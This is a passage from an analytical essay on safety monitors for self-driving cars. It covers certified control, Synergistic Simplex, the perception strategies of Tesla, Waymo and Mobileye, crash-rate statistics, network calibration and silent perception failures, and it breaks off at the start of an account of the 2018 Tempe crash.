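In certified control, the monitor leaves interpreting the scene to the main controller, which must give it a certificate containing the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings that support it and, where needed, an interpretation such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sensor cryptographically signs its readings, so the controller can choose which ones to submit but can't alter or fabricate them. If the certificate fails the monitor's checks, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

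The design works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take years of computing, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes almost no time. Similarly, the controller may need elaborate software, including neural networks, to pick out the lidar readings that show a clear path through snow. The monitor can check those readings with only arithmetic, without knowing how the controller chose them.

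For a car continuing along its lane, the monitor first verifies the signatures. It then checks that every reading comes from at least the stopping distance away. Finally, it checks that the readings cover the lane's whole cross-section, with no gap wider or taller than a set limit.

With these checks, a missed obstacle can make the car stop instead of drive on. A conventional monitor that receives an empty list of objects treats the road as clear. Suppose a certified-control car fails to detect a pedestrian who is closer than its stopping distance. If the controller includes the readings that reflect off her, they fail the distance check. If it leaves them out, the remaining readings have a hole, which fails the density check if it is larger than the permitted gap. The car stops if either check fails.

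The monitor projects each reading along its beam onto an imaginary upright plane at the stopping distance. Let $x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1}$ be the horizontal positions of the readings in one row. If neighbouring readings are at most $\delta$ apart and the outermost ones are within $\delta$ of the lane edges, any stretch of the lane wider than $\delta$ must contain a reading. For instance, a stretch that begins just after $x_i$ must reach $x_{i+1}$. A similar limit applies vertically. An obstacle within the stopping distance that exceeds both limits would therefore have blocked at least one beam in the certificate, and the distance that beam returned would have been too short to pass.

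The size of the permitted gap determines how small an obstacle the certificate can rule out. One setting in the 2020 version rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres. The gap between beams grows with distance, so at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph (113 km/h), the same setting rules out only obstacles at least 90 cm wide. At that distance it can rule out a car but not a motorcycle, which the simple 10% threshold also missed. The certificate is about 3 kilobytes, and the monitor checks it in tens of milliseconds. A stricter setting requires more readings and proportionately more time.

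The lidar has only 16 rows of beams at fixed angles, so taking more readings doesn't fill the vertical gaps between rows. The horizontal arm of a parking barrier can fit in one of these gaps and produce no reading. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so certified control doesn't eliminate needless stops.

### The race car and the proof

Jackson and colleagues built the lidar monitor into a one-tenth-scale race car. The car's controller used a fixed algorithm that treats returns with few neighbours as snow and leaves them out of the certificate. They dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the path was clear. They then altered the controller to wrongly discard returns from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificate because of the resulting gaps.

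The two tests show that the mechanism works in principle. The researchers report no number of trials or error rate, and the lidar experiment used no learned perception. The argument that the controller could contain a neural network is based on the design of the check, which is the same whatever software selects the readings.

The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162. But 2,064 of the controller's lines are general-purpose libraries, and only 98 are the researchers' own certificate code. A controller for a real car would be far larger, while the monitor need not grow much. The race car ran an earlier version of the monitor, which sorted the readings itself. The researchers later moved the sorting to the controller, which made the monitor shorter and easier to verify. They describe the two versions as functionally indistinguishable.

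The researchers first proved by hand that the shorter program performs the specified checks, stating what must be true at each step of the code. They then argued that a certificate that passes these checks rules out an obstacle above a certain size. Z3, an automated theorem prover, confirmed the rule about gaps along a line for rows of up to about 100 readings.

Jackson and colleagues appear to make a small error in extending their rule from one line to a whole grid. They conclude that if neighbouring rows are at most $u$ apart and a reading may lie up to $d$ above or below its row, any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than $u + d$ must block a beam. But the reading above the obstacle may be $d$ too high and the one below it $d$ too low, which leaves a gap of $u + 2d$. With rows 10 cm apart and a permitted deviation of 2 cm, an obstacle 13 cm high could fit between the readings, although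 the stated limit is 12 cm. Raising the limit to $u + 2d$ fixes the problem. Z3 couldn't have found the error, because the researchers gave it only the one-dimensional rule.

They did not implement signatures for the lidar either, but they measured how long signing would take. Signing and verifying 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret shared between the sensor and the monitor, and about half a second with RSA, a common public-key method. The shared secret is fast enough, but the sensor and the monitor must exchange it securely beforehand.

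### What a signature can't prove

A signature proves that a reading came from the sensor unaltered, but not that the reading is correct. If a knock tilts the lidar upwards so that its beams pass over a low obstacle, the lidar still signs the readings, and the monitor accepts them as evidence about the road. Jackson and colleagues therefore keep the sensors and actuators in the trusted base. Certified control removes the need to trust learned interpretation, but the controller and the monitor still depend on the same lidar.

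The density check catches some sensor faults. If a laser fails and its readings disappear, the certificate has a gap and the car stops. The principle, as Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues put it in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, is that only the presence of readings should count as evidence, never their absence. Applying this strictly is difficult because beams aimed at the sky never return, so they represent such beams as points at infinite distance. But a dark or mirror-like obstacle may also return nothing, and unless the sensor can distinguish the two cases, the certificate could record the obstacle as open space.

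Their version also covers moving objects. The controller groups the lidar points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The monitor checks that the points in a group are close together and move consistently, that points labelled as road lie at ground level, and that the view ahead has no holes. It then uses each object's velocity to calculate the stopping distance for that object. The checks catch a controller that has merged a pedestrian and a car into one object, but not one that has split a single object into several. They don't yet allow for sensor noise or missing points.

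The researchers tested the method on four scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. One was based on the fatal crash in Tempe, with a bicycle crossing the road. In the frame they present, the controller has correctly separated the bicycle from its surroundings, and the monitor detects that the bicycle is too close. The frame therefore shows the distance check, not recovery from a perception error like the one in Tempe.

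Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor, though they have not built this version. The controller would submit a list of directions to look in, and the monitor would take those readings itself. The monitor would still not have to interpret the scene, and a fault in the main lidar would no longer mislead both components.

### Checking lane lines

A monitor must also locate the lane, because an obstacle beside the road matters less than one ahead. Lidar gives distances, but lane markings are painted, and cars usually find them with cameras and neural networks. Jackson and colleagues therefore designed a certificate for lane lines. The controller submits a signed image and the curves it proposes as the lane's edges. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, and uses fixed edge-detection rules to check that they match bright markings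 in the image.

The researchers tested this on recorded drives with openpilot, driver-assistance software from Comma AI that uses a neural network to find lanes. The monitor caught several wrong lane lines, which openpilot itself corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected lines that were too faded or hidden by other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for a production car.

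Geometry and brightness are not always enough to identify lane markings. Bands of sunlight on a concrete barrier can resemble them, and the researchers point to a Tesla that almost hit a barrier, presumably for this reason. They added lidar readings to the certificate so that the monitor could check whether the supposed lines lay on the ground. On the model car, the monitor correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. However, it relied on the controller's estimate of where the ground was, so the software that made the estimate became part of the trusted base.

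### Using a learned output without checking it

Synergistic Simplex lets a safety layer use a learned output directly. Bansal and colleagues keep the lidar detector from Perception Simplex, but the safety layer now also receives the lane boundaries found by the learned software. In turn, it reports obstacles to the learned planner, which can then steer around them.

The lane boundaries divide the road into three zones. When the learned software misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle if it is in an adjacent lane, and ignores it if it is beyond the adjacent lanes. Perception Simplex has no lane information and treats its whole field of view as the car's own lane, which causes much of its needless braking.

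When the safety layer rejects a plan, it sends the planner the relevant constraints, such as the obstacle's position, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer brakes. The car therefore carries out only checked actions or the braking action prepared in advance. The proof assumes that the car's state stays fixed while the planner works, but a real car may be moving, so the safety layer would also have to start braking if the new plan arrived too late.

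### How faults spread

Letting learned lane boundaries into the safety layer is riskier, because faults can enter with them. Bansal and colleagues represent the driving software as a graph in which each node is a function, such as lane detection, and each arrow shows that one function depends on another. A fault passes along an arrow with some probability. They then sort learned functions by their position relative to the obstacle detector that the safety layer guards:

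- An upstream function feeds the obstacle detector, directly or through other functions.
- A downstream function depends on the obstacle detector.
- An independent function has no chain of arrows to or from the obstacle detector.

Perception Simplex does not allow its safety layer to use upstream outputs. Suppose a learned filter cleans the lidar data before obstacle detection and wrongly removes a truck. The learned detector would miss the truck, and so would a safety layer that used the filtered data. Perception Simplex would find the truck in the raw data. Bansal and colleagues also exclude downstream outputs, because these would create a loop that they can't analyse with their model.

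In certified control, the monitor receives only readings that the controller has filtered, which the rule in Synergistic Simplex forbids. Certified control remains safe because deleting an obstacle from the readings leaves a detectable gap. The rule applies to outputs that the safety layer uses without checking.

Independent outputs are allowed. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads to an unsafe plan, $f_2$ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane-detection fault misleads the safety layer. The table gives the probability of an unsafe outcome given the faults in the first column.

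| Faulty function | Learned software alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | $f_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | $f_1$ | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
| Both | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3$ |

If only obstacle detection fails, both designs prevent the unsafe outcome, which is what Bansal and colleagues mean when they claim that Synergistic Simplex preserves the guarantee. The designs differ when both functions fail. With $f_1 = 0.2$, $f_2 = 0.9$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, the probability of the unsafe outcome is 20% for Perception Simplex, 56% for Synergistic Simplex and 92% for the learned software alone. Bansal and colleagues' formula does not, in general, support their description of the added risk as marginal. If lane faults always mislead the safety layer, $f_3$ is 1 and Synergistic Simplex offers no more protection in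 this case than the learned software alone.

### What the simulations found

The researchers tested the lane link in CARLA with TransFuser++, a single learned model that turns sensor input into steering and braking. They recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present, so the car behaved as if it had missed the obstacle. They ran each of the three designs ten times in each of two scenarios, for 60 runs in total.

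When the obstacle stood in the car's lane, the learned software alone hit it in every run, while Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex never did. When the obstacle stood in the next lane, close to the car's path, none of the designs hit it, but Perception Simplex stopped so often that it completed only one route in ten. Synergistic Simplex completed seven in ten, and the learned software alone completed all of them. The completed routes took about 15 seconds with either safety layer and 10.5 seconds without one.

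If the runs were independent, a difference of seven completed routes to one would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the lane information probably reduced needless stops in this scene. But there was only one such scene, in clear daylight with no traffic. Synergistic Simplex also still stopped in three of its ten runs, when lane detection placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane.

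The simulations also assumed correct lane detection, so they never tested the case in which Synergistic Simplex is weaker than Perception Simplex. Because the learned software had an injected fault in every run, the results do not show how much needless braking the design avoids when that software is working properly.

TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints, so the researchers tested the link to the planner separately in nuPlan, another driving simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%) past an obstacle that its learned software had missed. It succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car reached the point where the safety layer would brake. Bansal and colleagues compare this result with CARLA, where every car with a safety layer stopped behind the obstacle. However, the two simulations used different planners, and CARLA runs ended as soon as the car stopped.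 A fairer comparison would run the same nuPlan planner with and without the link. No experiment has used both links together.

### Are lane and obstacle detection independent?

The argument for using lane boundaries depends on what counts as independent. Synergistic Simplex defines two functions as independent if neither depends on the other, so both may still depend on the same thing. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor inputs, and in their experiment both outputs come from TransFuser++.

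Driving tasks often share part of a neural network as well as a sensor. In many driving networks, one large encoder turns the image into numerical features, and a small "head" for each task uses them. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024) describes networks that attach heads for objects, drivable road and lanes to one encoder, which saves a great deal of computation. In *CERBERUS* (2022), a network of this type, the lane and object heads use the same input features. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that such designs dominate in practice for cars that rely on their own sensors, because computing power and time are limited.

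Suppose low sun disturbs the features from a shared encoder. The object head misses a stopped truck, and the lane head shifts the lane boundary sideways, so the truck appears to be in the next lane. The safety layer's lidar detector finds the truck, but the layer uses the shifted boundary, so it only releases the throttle. The car may hit the truck, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked.

The definition still classes the two heads as independent because no arrow leads from one to the other. But the encoder is upstream of the obstacle detector, and the encoder's fault reaches the safety layer through the lane head. Bansal and colleagues prohibited upstream outputs because of this same danger, which here involves one extra step.

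Automotive engineers use a stricter definition of independence. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, defines a cascading failure as one element's failure causing another to fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause makes several elements fail directly. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains that, in the 2011 edition, independence requires that neither kind of failure leads to a violation of a safety goal. Ruling out only cascading failures gives a weaker property called freedom from interference. The definition in Synergistic Simplex is closer to this weaker property because it excludes cascading failures between the two functions but allows common-cause failures.

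Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees safety in a joint failure. Perception Simplex guarantees safety only if obstacle detection alone is faulty, and a car with faulty lane detection may drift into oncoming traffic whatever its safety layer does. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which every Simplex design assumes will work.

The reply is correct that both designs have the same formal guarantee. But in the truck example, Perception Simplex prevents a crash that Synergistic Simplex may allow, even though the guarantee doesn't cover that crash. The comparison with brakes is also weak, because low sun doesn't make the brakes fail just when the detector misses a truck. With a shared encoder, a fault in obstacle detection may make a lane fault more likely, and the guarantee is then least likely to apply when the car needs it. How much this matters depends on how often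 the two fail together, which the simulations did not measure.

The lane certificate could reduce this risk. The safety layer could use the learned lane boundaries only when they pass the checks on geometry and image markings, and otherwise treat every obstacle as being in the car's lane. A faulty encoder could then prevent the safety layer from braking only by producing boundaries that match real or apparent markings. The car would make more unnecessary stops where paint has faded or traffic hides the lines, and a camera fault could still cause errors in both the network and the check.

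## The case for relying on learned perception

Perception Simplex and certified control are research designs that have been tested in simulators and on model vehicles. The companies that run or plan driverless taxis have mostly based their safety arguments on learned perception and large amounts of driving data. Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye all do this in some form, although they disagree about which sensors a car needs.

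### Tesla: cameras alone

Tesla argues that cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough for driving because people built roads for drivers who find their way by sight, according to Electrek's (2022) summary. It trains the networks on recordings from its customers' cars. In April 2021, Tesla wrote that "a vision-only system is ultimately all that is needed for full autonomy" (The Verge, 2021). It removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022, according to its support page. Later in 2022, it began to drop ultrasonic sensors too.

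Tesla also objects that radar can make perception worse, or "pollute" it, as Electrek put it. Radar locates objects only roughly, so the echo from a metal sign above the road can look like a stopped vehicle in the lane. If the cameras show an empty lane, the software has to choose which sensor to follow. Following the radar makes the car brake unnecessarily, but if the software always follows the cameras, the radar is useless.

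This worry is reasonable for the main controller but matters less for a monitor, because a disagreement between two sensors is often the only sign that one of them is wrong. Removing the radar ends the disagreement, but the cameras can still make the same errors, and the car then has nothing to check them against.

Tesla replaced ultrasonic sensors with an occupancy network, a neural network that estimates from camera images which parts of the space around the car are filled. Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision* quotes Tesla's 2022 claim that the network has a longer range than the old sensors and can tell objects apart. The detector in Perception Simplex does much the same task with fixed rules.

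By late 2026 Tesla was carrying passengers in Texas and Florida without a human supervisor in the car. The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* reports that unsupervised rides reached Dallas and Houston in April and three Florida cities in July. It also reports that more than 300 Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, were running in Austin by October. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) puts the total distance driven unsupervised at nearly two million miles.

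Tesla planned to extend the service to 24 hours a day, faster roads and more kinds of weather, but its head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the main obstacles to expansion were still technical, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). US regulators were investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system performs in poor visibility. Tesla's statements about cameras and radar do not make clear whether its cars run a separate check on the planned path.

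### Waymo: several sensors and learned interpretation

Waymo also relies on trained models to interpret the scene, but it rejects the idea that cameras are enough. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that cameras can roughly match a human driver, but that safety gains level off too early when sensing is weak. He cites a dust storm in Phoenix, where lidar detected a pedestrian who was barely visible to the cameras. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* contrasts his remarks with those of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who said in 2019 that anyone relying on lidar was "doomed".

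Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the learned parts of the company's driving system fit together. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to identify objects and compute numerical features. A slower model trained on both images and text interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose trajectories for the car.

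Waymo favours a few large models over many small hand-designed modules. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that the data should determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors". But Waymo does not let these models drive unchecked. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road cannot simply retry when they do.

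Waymo's onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent and separate, but also "AI-based". It is a safety monitor in the sense used here, though Waymo does not present it as free of trained models.

Waymo has by far the largest driverless record of the three companies. In April 2026 it was serving 11 US cities without safety drivers and making more than half a million trips a week, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026).

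### Mobileye: two subsystems that can each drive

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* argues against merging sensor data early. It says most cars carry complementary sensors, each of which supplies part of a single picture, so none can replace another. Mobileye instead built two subsystems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. Each has to detect everything that matters and build its own complete model of the surroundings. To show that each can drive alone, Mobileye runs one development fleet with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. In a production car, the camera subsystem leads and the radar-lidar subsystem backs it up. Mobileye says this arrangement also reduces the test data it needs.

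Each subsystem also uses more than one method. According to Mobileye's safety methodology, the camera software looks for vehicles both by pattern recognition and by triangulation between several cameras. Triangulation is geometry, although the software may need a trained model to match points between images. Of the three designs, Mobileye's comes closest to giving the car a second assessment of its surroundings from separate hardware, but the company does not claim that either subsystem is free of learned components.

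Mobileye uses a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to constrain the car's planned actions. Mobileye says the rule prevents accidents caused by bad decisions, and that it handles perception errors separately.

Mobileye does not yet have a driverless record like Waymo's. Volkswagen's autonomous ID. Buzz van, which uses Mobileye's technology, was carrying preselected passengers in tests in Hamburg in October 2026, according to Motor1's *Volkswagen trasforma l’ID. Buzz in un robotaxi modulare con 26 sensori*. Mobileye plans to open its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027, according to Popa's *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026).

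### What a simple detector cannot know

A plastic bag and a small child can return laser pulses from the same height and distance. A detector that measures only position has to treat them alike, so the car either brakes hard for rubbish or risks hitting a child. A trained model can often tell them apart. It can also recognise hazards that are not obstacles, such as Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside open lanes. A distance rule would let the car drive past because the space ahead is free, but the car should turn round or take another route.

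This is a strong argument for having learned perception somewhere in the car, but a weaker one against adding a non-learned path, because that path only has to catch solid objects the learned software has missed. Stopping needlessly for a plastic bag is still a problem, but how serious a problem depends on how often such stops happen.

Another problem, suggested by Waymo's phrase about brittle priors, is that a rule covers only what its engineer thought of. The lidar angle rule can miss a pane of glass, for instance, whereas a network trained on enough examples of glass doors might recognise one from its frame or reflections.

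Fixed rules and networks can both fail in unforeseen ways, but engineers can write down many of a fixed rule's limits before the car drives, as Bansal and colleagues did with glass. Nobody can draw up a comparable list for a large network, and developers usually learn about a gap when a test or an accident exposes it. The size of this advantage depends on how complete the written list is. The list for the lidar algorithm may be incomplete, since the proof does not cover the noise filter at the end.

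Defenders of learned perception can also argue that what matters is how many people get hurt, not whether the system can be analysed. A fleet's crash record covers everything that happened to it on real streets, including hazards that no one had specified, while a theorem about lidar beams covers stationary obstacles under stated assumptions. On this view, a system with a low measured crash rate is safe enough, whether or not anyone can explain how it recognises a pedestrian. The question is then how much driving it takes to measure that rate.

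### How many miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The chance that a fleet drives $n$ miles without one is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rn}.$$

If a fleet has no deaths over a distance in which that chance would be only 5%, it has shown a rate below $r$ at 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{r}.$$

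A common benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the average for all driving in the United States. Then $r = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and

$$n = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times the distance, or about 2.75 billion miles. By the same method, the distance needed to support the original claim rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 710 million with three.

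Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 on its Safety Impact Hub, where it publishes its crash data. The total was a little over 220 million at the end of March, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week and probably passed 275 million in early July.

That does not settle the matter, because the calculation applies only to miles driven without a death. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says that it has not driven far enough to test fatalities alone. It does report crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, and its percentages imply that there were about three. If none of them was fatal, the mileage through June supports an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the benchmark. If each killed one person, the limit is about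 2.9.

The benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's data. It counts deaths on every kind of US road, while Waymo counts crashes that involve its vehicles, and one death may involve several vehicles. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average because risk varies so much from place to place. It estimates that human drivers have 0.10 serious crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where it operates and 0.39 in San Francisco. The figure of 275 million miles is therefore only a guide to scale, and exceeding it does not prove that a fleet is safe.

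Tesla's record is too short to show whether its death rate is below the benchmark. Two million miles without a death would support an upper limit of about 150 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 140 times the benchmark. Even for injuries, the record could reveal only a very large difference, because human drivers would have just six or seven injury crashes over that distance at the rate Waymo estimates for Austin. Tesla's customers drive far more miles with the software under supervision, but those miles reflect the combined performance of the software and an attentive driver.

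### What Waymo's crash record shows

Less severe crashes happen often enough to measure. The hub estimates how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, using police reports adjusted for unreported crashes. The table compares that estimate with Waymo's count, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo |
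|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Across all crash types, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on only about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Even if Waymo's true average over this distance were about nine, it would record three or fewer only about 2% of the time.

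The precision of a comparison between Waymo's crash rate and human drivers' depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's fleet has had and how large the difference is. Adding billions of human miles to the benchmark barely changes it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objects that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the miles Americans drive each year, about 0.004% when The Verge reported the complaint. This objection therefore fails statistically, except for deaths, where Waymo agrees that it has too few miles.

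Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, which calls for some caution, but they used legally required crash reports, published the data for others to check and put the method through peer review. A larger limit is that the comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system can beat it without being safer than a careful driver.

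The result is still impressive for learned perception. A car that often overlooked people or fixed objects would probably hit more pedestrians and have more single-vehicle crashes, and Waymo has very few of either. Nearly half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear, which includes cars hitting a Waymo from behind as well as the reverse. Needless braking would likely do harm through crashes of this type, though Waymo also has only about half as many of them as estimated for human drivers. Perception Simplex has no road record to compare with Waymo's.

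### New software and old miles

The mileage calculation assumes a constant death rate, but developers keep changing the software. An update can fix one fault and introduce another, and Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by a series of software versions. Waymo says that most of its safety research pools all releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. At 4 million miles a week, a single unchanged version would need more than 15 months to cover 275 million miles. A version that lasted three months would cover about 50 million. Even with no deaths, that would show only that its death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles.

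The usual reply is that developers don't start from nothing with each release. In regression testing, they run the new version on many old situations, including past failures, and hold it back if it does worse. In a staged release, they put it on a few vehicles first and watch the results before extending it to more. Waymo (2025) has published its release criteria and says that an improved version reaches the road only after the company's safety process has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk.

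There is some evidence that this works. A peer-reviewed comparison at 56.7 million miles, which Waymo summarises, found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. At 271.3 million miles, the reductions were 93% and 96%. Nearly four-fifths of those miles came after the first 56.7 million, so if updates had regularly introduced serious faults, the reductions would probably have shrunk.

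Staged release catches common problems much more reliably than rare ones. At Waymo's average rates, ten million miles on a new version would produce about seven injury crashes but only 0.1 serious ones. An update that made serious crashes five times as frequent would still have a better than even chance of completing those miles without one.

Regression testing also has a weakness, because Waymo adapts one underlying model into the software that drives, the simulator that tests it and the critic that looks for bad driving in the logs. If that model tends to overlook a certain kind of obstacle, the critic may overlook it too. Waymo warns that without a discerning critic the driver risks "grading its own homework", and basing both on the same model makes that risk harder to rule out. Collisions don't depend on the critic's judgement, which is one reason the public crash record is more convincing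 than simulated miles.

### Why a good record does not show an independent monitor

A crash rate measures the main system and the monitor together. Let $p$ be the number of dangerous errors the main system makes per million miles, and $q$ the share of them that the monitor fails to stop. If every unstopped error causes a crash, the crash rate is $pq$. Waymo has about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. That rate could come from a main system that makes 0.01 dangerous errors per million miles with a useless monitor ($q = 1$), or from one that makes one dangerous error per million miles with a monitor that stops 99% of them ($q = 0.01$), and no number of crash-free miles can distinguish the two.

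Telling them apart requires examining the car's internal systems. Engineers could check the logs to see how often the monitor intervened when the main system had missed something. They could also delete obstacles from the main system's output and see whether the monitor responds, as Bansal and colleagues did in simulation. Finally, they could list what the monitor and the main system share to identify single faults that could defeat both.

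Waymo says the decoder that proposes trajectories also produces signals for validating them, using the same fused sensor data. It calls its validation layer "independent," which could mean independent of the planner alone or of perception as well. If the layer had no other information about the road, it would be independent only of the planner.

A defender of learned perception could argue that none of this matters if the overall rate is low enough. That is fair for the streets, weather and software that produced the record. But $p$ can rise when a fleet meets its first snow or receives a faulty update. If the monitor's sensing is separate, it may still catch most of the additional errors. If it shares the main system's perception, $q$ may rise along with $p$, and this could not be predicted from the earlier crash record.

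## Whether learned perception reports its own failures

Learned perception often gives no warning when its output is wrong, which is called a silent failure. If it did warn of every failure, a monitor that shares the main system's perception could still protect the car, because the car could then slow down or alert a driver.

### Why a missed object raises no alarm

A network that classifies images computes a score $z_i$ for each class it knows and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

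$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax probabilities from a classification network always add up to 1. Suppose a network has only the classes vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, and it outputs scores of 6, 1 and 0 for an image that shows nothing but dust. Softmax gives "vehicle" a probability of 99%. The formula has no term for "none of these" or "the camera is blinded". Developers can add a class for unknown things, but they have to train it on examples, and nobody has examples of everything the network might encounter.

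Training adjusts the network to give the correct label a high probability on the training images. It does not directly constrain the scores for images unlike those, so a high probability on such an image is an extrapolation, and it cannot be distinguished by its value alone from a high probability on a familiar image.

A missed object leaves even less for a monitor to inspect. Many object detectors propose many candidate boxes, score each one and discard those below a threshold, so the planner receives only the rest. If the threshold is 0.5 and the box around a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road scores 0.2, the planner receives the same list as it would if the pedestrian weren't there. Software could keep the discarded boxes for a monitor to examine, but almost all of them contain only background, and some missed objects never had a box.

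Occupancy networks, such as Tesla's, are better in this respect because they estimate the probability that each spot is occupied, including the one where the pedestrian stands. A monitor could react to an estimate of 40%, but at 2% it couldn't tell the spot from clear road.

### Confidence and calibration

A confidence score is useful to a monitor only if it matches how often the network is right. Engineers call a network calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$,

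$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

When a calibrated network assigns 90% confidence to 1,000 detections, about 900 of them are real. Developers can often calibrate a network by rescaling its confidence scores using labelled images kept out of training. The calibration then holds only on average, and only for images like those.

Suppose dust appears in 1% of the images and that only 60% of the detections reported at 90% confidence are real in dust. If the network is right 90.3% of the time in the other images, the average is

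$$0.99 \times 0.903 + 0.01 \times 0.60 \approx 0.90.$$

The network passes the calibration test even though its confidence is badly wrong in dust. If the car drives into a dust storm, every image comes from the condition in which that confidence is misleading. Testing each condition separately would reveal the problem if the developers thought to include dust and had enough images of it.

Calibration also covers only the detections that a network outputs, but for a safety monitor the objects it misses matter most. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians can still be perfectly calibrated if nine in ten of the detections it makes with 90% confidence are real, and so on for other confidence levels.

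### What hardware self-tests cover

A broken wire is much easier to notice than a failure in learned perception. Many industrial sensors transmit a measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. Even the lowest reading produces 4 milliamps, so if the wire breaks and the current drops to zero, the receiver recognises the fault immediately. Computers use similar checks, such as a timer that expires if a program stalls and a checksum that no longer matches if a message changes on the way. In each case, engineers know in advance what a healthy signal looks like.

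Safety laser scanners, which trigger protective stops around industrial machines and mobile robots, typically run several such tests. They measure a reference target inside the housing, check the front window for dirt, and briefly switch their outputs to prove that they can still signal a stop. If a test fails, the machine stops. Engineers summarise the value of these tests as diagnostic coverage:

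$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_D},$$

where $\lambda_D$ is the rate of all dangerous hardware failures and $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of those the tests detect. If a device has one dangerous failure per million hours and a coverage of 99%, it has one undetected dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

The formula counts only device failures, so it excludes cases where a working device can't sense what is in front of it. A laser pulse may pass through a glass door, and an ultrasonic pulse may glance off a slanted board and never return. Both sensors would pass every self-test and report free space, so non-learned sensors can fail silently too.

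Makers of such sensors can at least specify some of these blind spots, such as the darkest surface a scanner will detect at a given distance, and a buyer can test that limit with black cloth. Designers can also treat a missing echo as a lack of evidence, as certified control does with gaps in its lidar readings. A network's equivalent of a missing echo is a discarded box, which the network produces routinely in normal operation.

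### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that a perception failure can leave clear signs in the data without any component treating them as a fault. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system combined radar, lidar and cameras.

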